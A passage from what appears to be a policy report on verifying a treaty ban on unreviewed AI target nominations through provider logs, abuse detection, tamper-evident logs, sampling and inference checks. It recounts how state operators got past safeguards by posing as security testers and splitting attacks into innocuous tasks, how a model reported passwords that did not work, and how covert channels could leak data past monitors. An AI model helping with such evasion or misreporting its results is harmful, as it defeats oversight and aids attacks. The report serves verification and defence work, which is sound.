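Vetting records would help confirm the declared accounts, because the provider could check the declaration against the names, registration numbers and approved users in its files. The provider could also state that it had found no other accounts belonging to that army, but this would mean only that no other customer had identified itself as the army and that the provider's detectors had not exposed one. If the army declared ten accounts and hid an eleventh, the verifier would receive ten well-documented files that covered only the use the army was willing to show.

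## What abuse detection has revealed about states

A state that leaves an account off its treaty declaration also has to get it past the provider's abuse detection. This is the automated and human review of use for breaches of the provider's rules. OpenAI and Anthropic have used it to find many accounts that they believe governments or their contractors were running, and they publish some of the cases. These show roughly what a provider can learn about a state that is trying to hide.

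### From a flag to a report

In May 2026, someone asked Claude for help with a grant application for research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. The research would make the virus spread more easily and better evade the immune system, which could help in developing vaccines or weapons. Anthropic's biological classifier blocked the request. Staff investigated further because the application described civilian researchers, but a military research institute was to do the work, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

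The investigators traced the request to a platform that gave access to AI models to dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service. The platform sent its traffic through US machines and used a zero-retention service, which hid the text. But its developers built the platform using Claude on their own accounts, outside the zero-retention service, and there they described the scientists as customers who minded the blocks.

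Anthropic banned the accounts and told affected AI companies and government authorities what it had found. The operator regained access within days. A ban suits a company that wants to stop misuse, but a treaty verifier might prefer to leave the account open and keep watching. Anthropic also withheld the names of the countries and institutes from its public report, so a foreign government reading it would learn that a military institute was involved but not which country it belonged to.

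Some cases start with a tip. All Eyes on Wagner, a group that tracks the Russian mercenary company, led Anthropic to a Russian propagandist in the Central African Republic, and OpenAI pointed Anthropic to a political operator in Kenya. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse, about 16 a week, after its automated safeguards and investigators identified them.

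Investigators link accounts by looking for things that unrelated customers rarely share. Anthropic connected about 70 fake local news sites to one operator because they all ran from a single deployment. A shared IP address on a commercial VPN, a service that hides a user's location, is much weaker evidence because thousands of strangers may use the same address. Careful users leave little evidence that connects their accounts. A Russian-speaking malware developer opened ChatGPT accounts with temporary email addresses and abandoned each account after one conversation to make one small improvement, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Bans ChatGPT Accounts Used by Russian, Iranian, and Chinese Hacker Groups* (2025).

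Investigators then compare the activity with what others know about known hacking groups. OpenAI linked some of its banned accounts to APT5 and APT15, two groups that security researchers had already attributed to China. A match like this saves work, but if the earlier researchers named the wrong government, the provider repeats their mistake.

A verifier would want to know how often the detectors miss a real case and how often they flag an innocent customer. Published cases include only users who got caught, so they can't show the miss rate, but they do show some weak points. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from one Iranian user, but Anthropic's safeguards did worse when the user split the work into small, separate tasks. In one of three linked cases of surveillance by Chinese local security bodies, Claude complied over many sessions and no safeguard intervened.

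### The campaign Anthropic called GTG-1002

In the best-known case, in mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to break into computer networks. Anthropic labelled the group GTG-1002 and described it as Chinese and state-sponsored. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins (*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, 2025).

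The operators told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Their software divided each attack into technical tasks that each looked legitimate on its own. Claude scanned networks, found weaknesses, wrote attack code, tried stolen passwords and sorted stolen data, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. Claude sometimes claimed to have passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results.

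Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. It inferred this from the pace, volume and pattern of the requests, which at the peak numbered thousands and arrived several per second. Far more data also went into the model than text came out, which suggests that Claude was sorting stolen files rather than explaining things to a reader. Request logs are good evidence that a model did most of the work, because nobody can type several detailed instructions a second. The exact percentage is less certain, because Anthropic published no formula for it and an hour of scanning is hard to compare with a two-minute decision to attack a ministry.

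Timestamps in a log could also show that no one reviewed a target nomination, for example if a planning tool sent a request for a ranking of targets and, one second later, a request for a strike order against the top one.

Anthropic gave much less support for naming China. It called the group well-resourced and professionally coordinated, described the targets, and suggested that the operators had handed their access to other teams. None of this identifies a Chinese agency. Ten months later, Anthropic wrote that sophistication was no longer a reliable sign of who was behind an operation, since AI now lets individuals do work that used to take a team. Anthropic may well have had stronger evidence that it withheld to protect its methods or partners.

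Security researchers complained that they couldn't check the account. Reports on break-ins usually include indicators of compromise, traces such as network addresses and file fingerprints that other defenders can look for in their own systems. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* identified the lack of these indicators as the main omission. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher in Britain, made the same criticism and said the techniques were all off-the-shelf, according to the security news site CyberScoop. Another researcher, Daniel Card, called the report "a marketing stunt" (heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*). In The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, a consultant objected that the report gave no hint of the basis for attribution. The same article quoted Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist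 at Anthropic's competitor Meta, telling a US senator that he was being played by people who wanted "regulatory capture".

Indicators of compromise would have settled only part of this. A company on the target list could have searched its own records for the attackers' addresses and confirmed that someone had broken in. To check the 80 to 90 per cent figure, it would have needed Anthropic's request logs. An address or a piece of attack code also rarely identifies a government by itself, particularly when the attackers use public tools.

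### What the 2026 cases add

Anthropic published more of its evidence in September 2026. For many cases it listed the attackers' web domains and network addresses, and it included snippets of malicious code and prompts, according to an Associated Press story carried by WDBO.

Another company's reporting supports one of these cases. Anthropic found a group using Claude to spy on Ukrainian and European governments and makers of military drones, and judged its activity consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage group. The group had taken over hotel guest Wi-Fi to infect visitors' devices, a method Microsoft had described in July under the name CaptiveCrunch. The match makes the break-ins easier to believe, but the two companies may have exchanged information before they published, so a verifier shouldn't treat them as independent sources.

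OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a case based on a single ChatGPT account, which an individual associated with Chinese law enforcement used to edit status reports on "cyber special operations" against critics of the government. The reports described an effort involving at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake social media accounts. The user also asked for a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who was about to become prime minister of Japan, but ChatGPT refused. Later status reports suggested that the operation had gone ahead without ChatGPT.

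OpenAI then looked for traces of these operations elsewhere. Hashtags attacking Takaichi had appeared on a forum for Japanese artists in late October (Lyngaas, 2026, *OpenAI uncovers global Chinese intimidation operation through one official's use of ChatGPT*). The user had also described faking a dissident's death with an obituary and photographs of a gravestone, and false rumours of that death did spread in 2023.

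This is unusually good evidence, because the text described an operation that mostly ran on other tools, including AI models on the operators' own machines. A verifier could learn about deployments that no provider can see from one careless official. In June, China-origin accounts revealed some of their precautions in the same way, by having ChatGPT polish their work reports (OpenAI, *June 2026 Threat Report*, 2026).

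People exaggerate in reports to their bosses, so a verifier who believed every status report would accuse some states of things they only claimed to have done. In October 2026, OpenAI banned Russia-origin accounts behind a fake research centre in Latin America. The operators had asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for even if they had not been involved, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*. Internal reports from an Iranian operation that OpenAI exposed at the same time seemed to inflate its success with misleading calculations (Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns*).

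Anthropic often states how sure it is of a link to a government. The table gives six cases from its September report.

| Activity | Who Anthropic thinks was behind it | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Building tools to identify and profile Iranians | Units tied to Iranian paramilitary domestic security | High |
| Influence campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | Officials of the United Arab Emirates | High |
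| Daily briefings on Chinese dissidents | A contractor with government clients | Medium |
| Recruiting informants on Uyghur fighters in Syria | A contractor for Chinese state security | Low |
| Software to rank air-defence targets, some in Taiwan | A researcher linked to Chinese military institutes | None given |
| Software for a swarm of attack drones | Russian freelancers, not a state body | None given |

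The strongest evidence linking accounts to states often came from what users typed and uploaded. Iranian propagandists hid behind VPNs and foreign phone numbers, but named their institutions and jobs in conversation and uploaded documents with official footers. Language and working hours are weaker evidence. OpenAI placed one set of accounts in mainland China because the users wrote in Simplified Chinese and were active in Chinese business hours while posing as a Hong Kong firm. That may be enough to identify a country, but not an employer. In another case OpenAI could not determine nationality and described the behaviour only as consistent with North Korean schemes (OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025)). A verifier would also have to consider that a rival intelligence service could type in the name of an Iranian ministry to frame Iran.

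The Taiwan case comes closest to the targeting rule. The user had Claude build about 16 software modules that ranked radars, missile sites and command posts by value and vulnerability, and recommended which to suppress first. Midway through, the user changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. Account metadata and flagged text pointed to Chinese research bodies, including the Academy of Military Sciences of the People's Liberation Army. Anthropic had seen someone build a targeting tool, but had no evidence that an army used it. The user had also connected the software to a model on an internal network, so it might keep working after the ban.

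An Iran-linked user had Claude compile handbooks with recommendations for targeting US naval forces, based on public photographs, ship transponder data and satellite imagery. The recommendations might count as target nominations, although the account would not show whether anyone acted on them.

Logs can also date events that the provider cannot observe. A weapons cell in northern Yemen test-fired a guided rocket and within hours asked Claude why it had failed. A verifier with satellite images or radar data from that day could check whether a launch took place.

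### Why most flags would be wrong

These cases are the ones that remained after investigation. A verifier who received the raw flags would mostly see innocent people, because state-run accounts are rare.

Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, and states run 500 of them for a purpose the provider forbids. Its detector correctly flags 400 of those accounts (80 per cent) and misses 100. It also wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the other 9,999,500 accounts, which adds about 10,000 false alarms. Only 400 of the roughly 10,400 flags, or 3.8 per cent, are correct.

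The provider could make the detector stricter. If the detector then caught half the state accounts and wrongly flagged 0.01 per cent of non-state accounts, it would produce 250 correct flags and about 1,000 false ones. One flag in five would be right, but the provider would miss the other 250 state accounts.

The alternative is to investigate. In an invented example, an analyst spends two hours on each flag, dismisses 98 per cent of the false alarms and mistakenly dismisses 5 per cent of the state accounts. A colleague then spends 40 hours on each remaining case and dismisses 95 per cent of the false alarms and 10 per cent of the state accounts.

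| Stage | Accounts examined | State accounts left | Innocent accounts left | Share correct | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | 10,000,000 | 400 | 10,000 | 3.8% | 0 |
| Two-hour review | 10,400 | 380 | 200 | 66% | 20,800 |
| 40-hour investigation | 580 | 342 | 10 | 97% | 23,200 |

The final list is reliable, but producing it takes 44,000 hours, or a year's work for more than 27 people at 1,600 hours each. Staff also read the conversations of about 10,000 innocent customers, and the list still misses 158 of the 500 state accounts. The ten innocent accounts left on it matter more in a treaty than in ordinary moderation, because a false accusation against a government might damage the agreement. In ordinary moderation, a company can apologise to the customer and restore the account.

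Linking accounts reduces the work, because analysts can investigate a group once instead of each account separately. Anthropic, for example, traced 16 accounts to two Iranian units. AI can also help analysts read the records. Anthropic's staff used Claude extensively to analyse the GTG-1002 data, but still took ten days to map that one campaign.

### Company rules and treaty rules

Providers built these detectors to enforce their own policies. Anthropic forbids customers to design weapons or surveil people without their consent. It also doesn't serve China, Russia or Iran, so a Chinese military researcher breaks its rules just by logging in. All six cases in the weapons section of its September report came from China, Russia and Yemen.

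An army with a contract, by contrast, may have terms that allow intelligence analysis, and US defence customers can have a separate usage policy. If the contract lets headquarters use a model to rank military objects, officers could pass the top item to the artillery without reading the list. That would break the targeting rule but no company rule, so if the detector flagged it, the provider's staff could correctly close the case as permitted use.

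Conduct can also break a provider's rules without breaching a treaty. The fake obituary broke OpenAI's rules but would be irrelevant to a treaty on targeting. Even the software with the Taiwanese targets might comply with the targeting rule, which forbids unreviewed nominations but does not cover building tools or running simulations.

A provider's rules can also change while a treaty is in force. In February 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic a deadline to loosen its safeguards or risk losing a Pentagon contract, as Lyngaas reported. A provider that gave in to such a demand would report fewer violations by that customer the next month, even if the customer's conduct had not changed. A certificate that a ministry had never broken its provider's policy would therefore show a verifier only that the ministry had stayed within its contract.

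### A detector for the targeting rule

The parties to a treaty could ask providers to run a detector written for the treaty. They would first have to agree on what counts as a nomination and turn that definition into examples for training and testing a classifier. Armies are unlikely to hand over real target lists, so the parties would have to invent some. They would also need harmless examples that look similar, such as lists of bridges ranked for repair or villages ranked for evacuation.

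The detector would have to evaluate the planning tool's three requests together. It would need to keep their text long enough to connect them, and to combine records if the army used several providers.

The detector would work much better on a short list of declared military accounts than on all customers. Suppose an army declares 200 accounts and uses 20 of them to nominate targets. At the same 80 per cent detection rate, the detector flags 16 of the 20. False alarms would be far more common than among the general public, because much lawful military work resembles targeting. If the detector wrongly flags 10 per cent of the other 180 accounts, or 18, then nearly half of the 34 flags are correct, and a small team could investigate them all in a few weeks. The detector would still miss four targeting accounts, and any account the army hadn't declared.

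The army must not see which of its requests are flagged, because it could reword its prompts to avoid detection. The Russian group that broke into hotel Wi-Fi did something similar when it had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware and rebuild it until they didn't. An army would see the flags under the arrangements in which customers hold their own monitoring data. Inspectors would also need to send test requests through accounts that look like ordinary military ones, to measure the error rates themselves.

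All this would detect nominations, but the rule forbids only those made without human review. To help the provider check for review, the planning tool would have to send it a named officer's signed approval for each list, with the times when the officer opened the list and made the decision. The detector could then flag every nomination that had no approval or was approved three seconds after the list was opened, but it would miss an officer who left each list open for ten minutes and approved it unread.

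## Making company records credible to a foreign inspector

Suppose the detector flags a nomination that no officer approved, and the provider's home state lets it show the record to a foreign inspector. The army's government can answer that the company made the record up. To count as evidence against a government that denies everything, the record has to pass four tests:

- It is authentic: the provider's machines wrote it when the request arrived, and nobody has changed it since.
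- It belongs to a complete log, with an entry for every request and not only the harmless ones.
- The inspector can check it without seeing other customers' secrets.
- The accused state can't plausibly dismiss it as forged.

A provider may be sure that its records are authentic, but the accused state has no reason to trust the provider's systems. Amazon's CloudTrail, for example, protects cloud activity logs with digests, short codes that reveal later changes. This protection depends on trusting AWS, the operator, and it fails when the operator is a party to the dispute, as *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) points out. A foreign army accused on the basis of an American company's logs would probably see the company as a party to the dispute.

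### Sealing the log

A tamper-evident log is a record built so that others can detect later changes or deletions. It relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, changing one comma gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash.

With four records, A to D, the provider would take these steps:

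1. Hash each record together with a random number. The random number stops outsiders from guessing a short prompt and confirming the guess by hashing it.
2. Join the hashes of A and B and hash the result to get AB. Do the same with C and D to get CD.
3. Join AB and CD and hash them again to get the root. Cryptographers call the whole structure a Merkle tree.
4. Send the root to the verifier, who files it with the date and time.

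Six months later, the verifier asks for record C. The provider hands over C and its random number, the hash of D, and AB. The verifier hashes C, combines that hash with the hash of D to get CD, combines CD with AB, and compares the result with the root on file. A match proves that C was in the log, in exactly this form, when the verifier received the root. If someone had since changed one digit of a coordinate, the roots would differ. The verifier learns nothing about the contents of A, B or D.

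Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to the proof, so a log of a million records needs about 20 hashes. *Right to History* (2026) cites earlier work in which a log of 80 million events needed a proof of 3 kilobytes. The method is widely used. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs, uses it to record the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Its operators can prove that today's log contains everything in yesterday's, so they can't change past records unnoticed.

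Sealing would help where the customer holds the readable log, as some zero-retention customers now do. An army could still destroy a record or refuse to open it, but it couldn't change the record without the verifier noticing. The seal doesn't preserve the text, however, so if the provider deletes prompts after 30 days, the verifier will have the root but no prompts to check against it.

The seal also covers only the records that went into the tree. If the provider never logged a request, the other records still produce a valid root and every proof still works. Numbering the entries would expose a deletion, but not a request that was never numbered, because it leaves no gap. The seal doesn't guarantee that a record is true, either. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) considers an intruder who controls a provider's servers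 and wants to smuggle out the model. The intruder could leave some answers out of the log, or log the answer the model would have given while sending out something else.

Records can also disappear without any cheating. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) found that when two programs wrote to one log at the same time, 9.66 per cent of records disappeared without an error message. With eight programs, 31.32 per cent did. A large provider may well use more reliable software, but an inspector would have to test it before treating a missing record as evidence of cheating.

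Receipts can expose some omissions from a provider's log. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) studies receipts for the decisions made by an AI system's policy checks, with explicit rules on when each record is safely stored. A provider could similarly return a signed receipt with every answer, and a customer whose receipt matched no log entry could prove the omission. But an army that had broken the targeting rule would benefit from the omission and would not report it.

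### How many records to check

A verifier can't read every record, so it would check a random sample. If a fraction f of the records breaks the rule, the chance that one randomly chosen record is clean is 1 - f, and the chance that n chosen records are all clean is (1 - f)^n. The chance of finding at least one breach is therefore:

1 - (1 - f)^n

If one record in 1,000 breaks the rule (f = 0.1%) and the verifier checks 3,000, the chance is about 95 per cent. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, give a similar figure of 96 per cent for 3,200 checks. The size of the log hardly matters unless the sample is a large part of it, but the rarity of the breach matters a great deal:

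| Share of records that break the rule | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

For the ministry that sends 100,000 requests a month, 50 of them nominations, a verifier would have to read about 6,000 requests to have a 95% chance of finding at least one nomination. If the ministry made only one nomination, the verifier would have to read 95,000 to have the same chance.

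The formula assumes a checker that recognises every breach it sees. If the checker recognises only half, the chance of detecting at least one breach falls from 95 to 78 per cent. If it also wrongly flags 1 per cent of lawful requests, the 3,000 checks turn up about 30 false alarms and one or two real breaches.

Sampling single requests would also miss the planning tool, which splits each nomination across three requests. A random sample of 3,000 requests out of 100,000 would include all three parts of a given nomination only about 27 times in a million. The verifier should therefore sample whole sessions, or everything an account sent in a given hour.

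Neither the provider nor the army should be able to predict or influence the choice of records to open. The provider can lodge the root first, and then each side can commit to a secret number by handing over its hash. Both sides then reveal their numbers, which together determine the records to open. Neither side can steer the result, because each committed before seeing the other's number.

### Looking for requests that nobody logged

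Sampling finds breaches only among logged requests. The International Atomic Energy Agency has a comparable problem with nuclear material that a facility leaves off its books. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) explains that a facility lists all its material by type, quantity and location, and the agency compares the list with its own inspection data to detect losses. Krawec considers a similar inventory of data-centre hardware sound in principle but hard to achieve soon, because no international body has the power to demand one.

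For AI, the equivalent is compute accounting. The data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, the verifier checks the entries, and the operator then tries to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. This suits the ban on large training runs that Scher and Thiergart had in mind, because training uses so much computing, but it works badly for target lists.

Suppose a data centre has 1,000 chips, or 24,000 chip-hours a day, and its records account for all but 500 of those hours, an error of about 2 per cent. At 2,000 tokens per chip per second, a rate Cankaya and colleagues use in their estimates, the missing hours could process 3.6 billion tokens. The planning tool uses 13,480 tokens over three requests to produce a target list, so the missing hours would be enough for about 267,000 lists.

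Inspectors could check the register with sensors on the power supply. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) compares the declared work with the electric current the chips draw, and the recordings it cites include training hidden within work declared as serving customers. Scher and Thiergart think such measurements will probably work poorly against a state that is trying to deceive inspectors. Even a sensor that always distinguished training from inference wouldn't show whether a model was writing a target list or a recipe, since both are inference.

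Cankaya and colleagues propose to fingerprint the network traffic instead. Their device sits on the cables between the data centre's chips and the outside world. It hashes requests after the data centre has decrypted them, hashes outgoing answers, and sends only the hashes to the verifier. A passive optical splitter, which divides a beam of light in two, gives the operator an identical copy of what the device sends. The operator can then confirm that the hashes are correct and that the device sends nothing else, and neither side has to trust a processor supplied by the other.

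The verifier later picks hashes at random and demands the data behind them. If an answer went out without a log entry, the operator would have traffic it couldn't explain. The operator has to store the full text for as long as the treaty requires, which rules out zero retention and a 30-day default.

The method works only if data can leave the building solely through the monitored cables, so inspectors would also have to check for hidden transmitters. It also leaves a few covert channels, which would matter if the provider was helping the army. An operator could fake a hardware failure and choose where an answer breaks off. In an answer of up to 8,000 tokens, that choice can carry about 13 bits. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak roughly 1,000 bits a day this way, which is far too little to steal a model. Two faked failures could still reveal the planning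 tool's entire ranking of nine locations, because there are only 362,880 possible orders and 19 bits are enough to specify one.

Nobody had tested the complete device when Cankaya and colleagues published the design in 2026. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits. They point to existing network equipment that runs at full speed, and expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

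### Running the request again

Even a complete log may list the wrong model. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) explains that when a service hosts other companies' models, there is no cryptographic proof that the named model is the one running. The host may be running an older or cheaper version. An inspector can test the claim by giving the logged prompt to the declared model and comparing its answer with the logged one.

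The comparison is difficult because rerunning a prompt can produce a different answer. A model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks one using random numbers generated from a starting value, the seed. The same seed should produce the same answer, but chips round numbers slightly differently depending on what else they are processing. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 runs of the same prompt produced 80 different answers, even though the software always picked the most likely token.

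Karvonen and colleagues avoid this problem by checking the logged answer instead of generating a new one. They feed the prompt and the logged answer to a trusted copy of the model in a single pass and calculate which token the model would have picked at each position. More than 98 per cent of tokens match when the provider has been honest. Where a token differs, the method measures how far it fell short of the expected one, then averages this gap over many tokens.

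They tested the method on three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. To imitate a cheating provider, they compressed the weights to 4-bit numbers, which makes a model cheaper to run. Within 300 tokens, the method separated the compressed model from the real one with a score above 0.999, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They calculated the score for settings that wrongly flag at most 1 per cent of honest batches. Subtler changes took thousands of tokens to detect. The basic version of the method missed a small change in the randomness setting when the honest runs of the largest model came from different kinds of chip, but other ways of combining the scores caught it.

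The verifier needs the weights and the seeds, and it can get a closed model's weights only with the developer's help. Karvonen and colleagues also haven't tested the method on speculative decoding, a common way to speed up inference in which a small model drafts tokens for a larger one to check.

Other methods require the provider to produce extra evidence during or after each run. *TensorCommitments* (2026) has the provider commit to values computed inside the model. zkLLM, an older system, produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a computation was correct without revealing the weights. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reduces the computation needed for such proofs by proving only randomly chosen parts of a run.

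| Method | Result | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Token comparison, Karvonen and colleagues | Detects 4-bit compression within 300 tokens | Needs weights, seeds and similar hardware |
| Saved internal values, Karvonen and colleagues | Detects it within 2 tokens | Doesn't check how the software picked the tokens |
| *TensorCommitments* | 96.02% detection, against 82.59% for an earlier method, TOPLOC | Doesn't prove that the whole run was correct |
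| zkLLM | Proves the full computation | 803 seconds per token on a 13-billion-parameter model |
| *Seal, Then Sample* | Works on a 70-billion-parameter model | 1.86% chance of catching a single faulty part per run |

At zkLLM's speed, proving the planning tool's 150-token ranking would take more than 33 hours. *Seal, Then Sample* has a 1.86 per cent chance of detecting cheating in a single run. If a provider cheated in the same way on every request, the sampling formula gives a 95 per cent chance of catching it within 160 independent checks, but a single false answer among thousands of genuine ones would probably go undetected.

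These methods are close to practical use for a provider checking its own servers, or for a customer checking an open-weight model on someone else's servers. Both want to know whether a service is running correctly in general, whereas a treaty inspector wants to know whether one particular answer is genuine and may have only 150 tokens to judge by.

### Checking the text in private

The sampled prompts have to be checked, but an army won't let a foreign inspector read them. One option is confidential computing, in which a chip runs only approved software and signs a statement identifying what it ran. The provider would load the sealed records, the software would check them for nominations, and the inspector would receive only a count of breaches. But Scher and Thiergart warn that existing AI chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. A state that extracted a chip's secret signing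 key could sign false statements.

A government may also distrust the chip's maker, suspecting that a rival had a flaw built into the hardware. According to a 2026 survey by Ilhan and colleagues that Cankaya and colleagues cite, no single way of checking a chip's design and manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable opponent. A software update cannot repair such a flaw.

The alternative is a small data centre that both sides have inspected and both guard. Harack and colleagues call it a mutually verified data centre, and Baker and colleagues propose small trusted clusters for the same purpose. The provider would send the sampled records and the weights there, and the machines would rerun the requests and apply the treaty's detector. Because the facility would handle only a sample, it could use slow, simple hardware that is easier to inspect. Rinberg and colleagues suggest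 letting only the verdict leave such a server, so that even a compromised machine could leak very little.

Even a verdict can reveal secrets if the inspector chooses the questions. An inspector who could ask whether any prompt mentioned a certain bridge, then a certain road, would soon know the army's plans, so the parties would have to agree on the questions in advance. The army's government would also want to examine the detector's code to make sure that it searched for nothing else. But the code would help the army reword its prompts to avoid detection, just as seeing its flagged requests would. Changing the detector between inspections would limit this, although the army would have less time to study each version before approving it.

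No such facility exists yet. Baker and colleagues, whose working paper has not been formally peer reviewed, expect states to be able to evade most technical checks until research advances substantially. Scher and Thiergart suggest that, in the meantime, physical access can often substitute for missing technology. Inspectors and army officers could open the chosen records together in a guarded room, with unrelated names and places covered. This would expose more to the inspectors than a machine would, so an army might accept it for 30 disputed records but not for 3,000.

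### What the accused state could still deny

Suppose the inspector obtains a prompt from the army's account asking for nine places to be ranked by military value, along with the answer. The army's government says the company wrote both last week. If the company lodged the root in March, that claim is false.

The government might then say that the company forged the exchange in March for later use. Rerunning the request would expose a forger who had attached an incriminating answer to a harmless prompt, but not a careful one who had written an incriminating prompt, run it through the model and logged the genuine answer.

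To rule that out, the record must contain something that only the army could have supplied. A treaty could require declared military accounts to sign every request with a secret key that the army keeps. The provider could check the signature but not produce it. The army's government could also receive its own copy of the traffic hashes, compare them with the requests its machines had sent, and object at once to any it didn't recognise. If it didn't object then, a later claim of forgery would be much weaker.

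The government could still say that someone had stolen the key, and this would be more believable if it had reported the theft before the inspector asked for the record. A request from an undeclared account would carry no army signature, so the government could say that the account belonged to somebody else.

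## The provider's home state and the law on disclosure

An inspector can test a record only if the provider is allowed to hand it over, which depends mostly on the law of the provider's home state. That state can demand the company's records, forbid the company to mention the demand, and decide what foreigners may see. It may also be one of the company's customers. In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 also asks AI companies to give the government a month's access to advanced models before release, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Given these ties, an inspector from a rival state would hesitate to treat a US provider as a neutral witness, even if its staff were honest.

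### What a US provider may reveal

The main US rules are in the Stored Communications Act of 1986. The U.S. Code's *Voluntary disclosure of customer communications or records* (2010) forbids companies that offer communication or remote computing services to the public from knowingly revealing the content of customers' communications, with some exceptions. Remote computing means storing or processing customers' data over a network, which seems to describe an AI provider. But the ban on remote computing services applies only if the provider may use the content only for storage and processing, so a company whose terms let it use prompts for other purposes might fall outside that part of the ban.

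The exceptions allow disclosure when the customer consents or when the company needs to protect its own rights or property. A treaty could therefore require each army to consent to disclosure when it opens an account. An army that later withdrew its consent would in effect be refusing an inspection.

The Act restricts metadata less than content. Providers may share non-content records with non-governmental persons, as PolicyRisk explains in its summary of the law. Section 2711 defines a "governmental entity" as a federal, state or local body in the United States, so a foreign ministry or treaty secretariat doesn't count. On this reading, a US provider could volunteer an army's account name and token counts to a foreign inspector, although it couldn't freely give the same data to the FBI. The inspector would still need the army's consent or another exception to read the prompts.

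US authorities can require a provider to hand over stored content, usually with a warrant, under the section reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*. A foreign government can't use that power directly. It can ask the US government for help, or send orders to US companies itself if it has an agreement under the CLOUD Act of 2018, as Britain and Australia do. These agreements cover only orders about serious crime, and breaking the targeting rule might not be a crime anywhere. Congress intended them for governments that share a commitment to the rule of law, privacy and civil liberties, according to its findings in the U.S. Code, and the United States is unlikely to sign one with China.

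The home state can also keep its demands secret. Under section 2705(b), a court can order a provider not to tell anyone about a warrant or subpoena if disclosure would, for example, seriously jeopardise an investigation. Section 2709 lets the FBI demand a customer's name, address, length of service and certain billing records in counterintelligence cases without first going to a judge. The FBI can forbid the provider to reveal the demand if a senior official certifies that disclosure might endanger national security or interfere with diplomatic relations. A treaty dispute could easily meet the diplomatic test.

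These orders bar a provider from disclosing the demand for records but don't, on their face, bar it from disclosing the records themselves. A provider under such an order might still be free to show a treaty inspector an army's token counts. But it couldn't tell the inspector that the FBI had already asked for them, a fact the accused army would want to know.

### European and Chinese law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation protects information about identifiable people. It covers a log that contains an officer's name, or a network address that can be traced to her, even though it doesn't protect the defence ministry she works for. Under Article 48, an order from a foreign court or authority to hand over such data can be recognised or enforced only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance, unless the regulation offers another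 ground for the transfer. The transfer rules cover international organisations as well as foreign countries. A company that breaks them risks a fine of up to 4 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

A treaty could overcome this obstacle more easily than the American ones, because it could be the agreement that Article 48 requires. It could also require providers to replace officers' names with codes. But the regulation doesn't determine what a European provider may reveal about its own country's army. EU members keep responsibility for their national security, so French secrecy law, for example, covers the French army's secrets.

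Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask for that help, and the law doesn't require a court order. Under Article 36 of the Data Security Law of 2021, organisations in China need official approval before they give data stored there to a foreign judicial or law enforcement body. Lawyers could argue over whether a treaty secretariat is such a body, but a Chinese company would be unwise to give it the army's prompts without approval.

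A US provider can challenge a secrecy order in an independent court, and a Chinese provider has no comparable protection. This difference matters a great deal to the companies and their customers, but less to an inspector asking about the home state's own army, because neither provider is likely to win the right to publish its government's military secrets.

### One provider with two military customers

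Suppose a US provider serves the US Army and the army of another treaty party, and both use its model to nominate targets without human review. The provider can ban the foreign army and publish what it found, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done with Chinese and Iranian users. Its terms of service or the exception for protecting its own rights may permit the disclosure. But if the US Army's work is classified, an employee who described it without permission could go to prison. A provider that objected in private could lose the contract, a threat the Pentagon has already made against Anthropic.

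When it negotiated the treaty, the foreign government would see that a US company could expose the foreign government's breaches but not those of the United States. The threat reports published by Anthropic and OpenAI would strengthen its suspicion, because most of the governments the companies accuse in them are US rivals. The reports can't show that the US government behaves better, since a company has no reason to ban a customer for something its contract allows.

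The provider might also tell only its own government. The United States could use the information to prepare sanctions or warn an ally. Information that one government holds and shares as it chooses is intelligence, and the other parties have to take that government's word for it. A record can serve as evidence in a treaty dispute only if it is open to every party on the same terms and the accused state has a chance to answer it. Intelligence can still help if it leads to an inspection whose results all parties can examine.

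### Microsoft and the Israeli military

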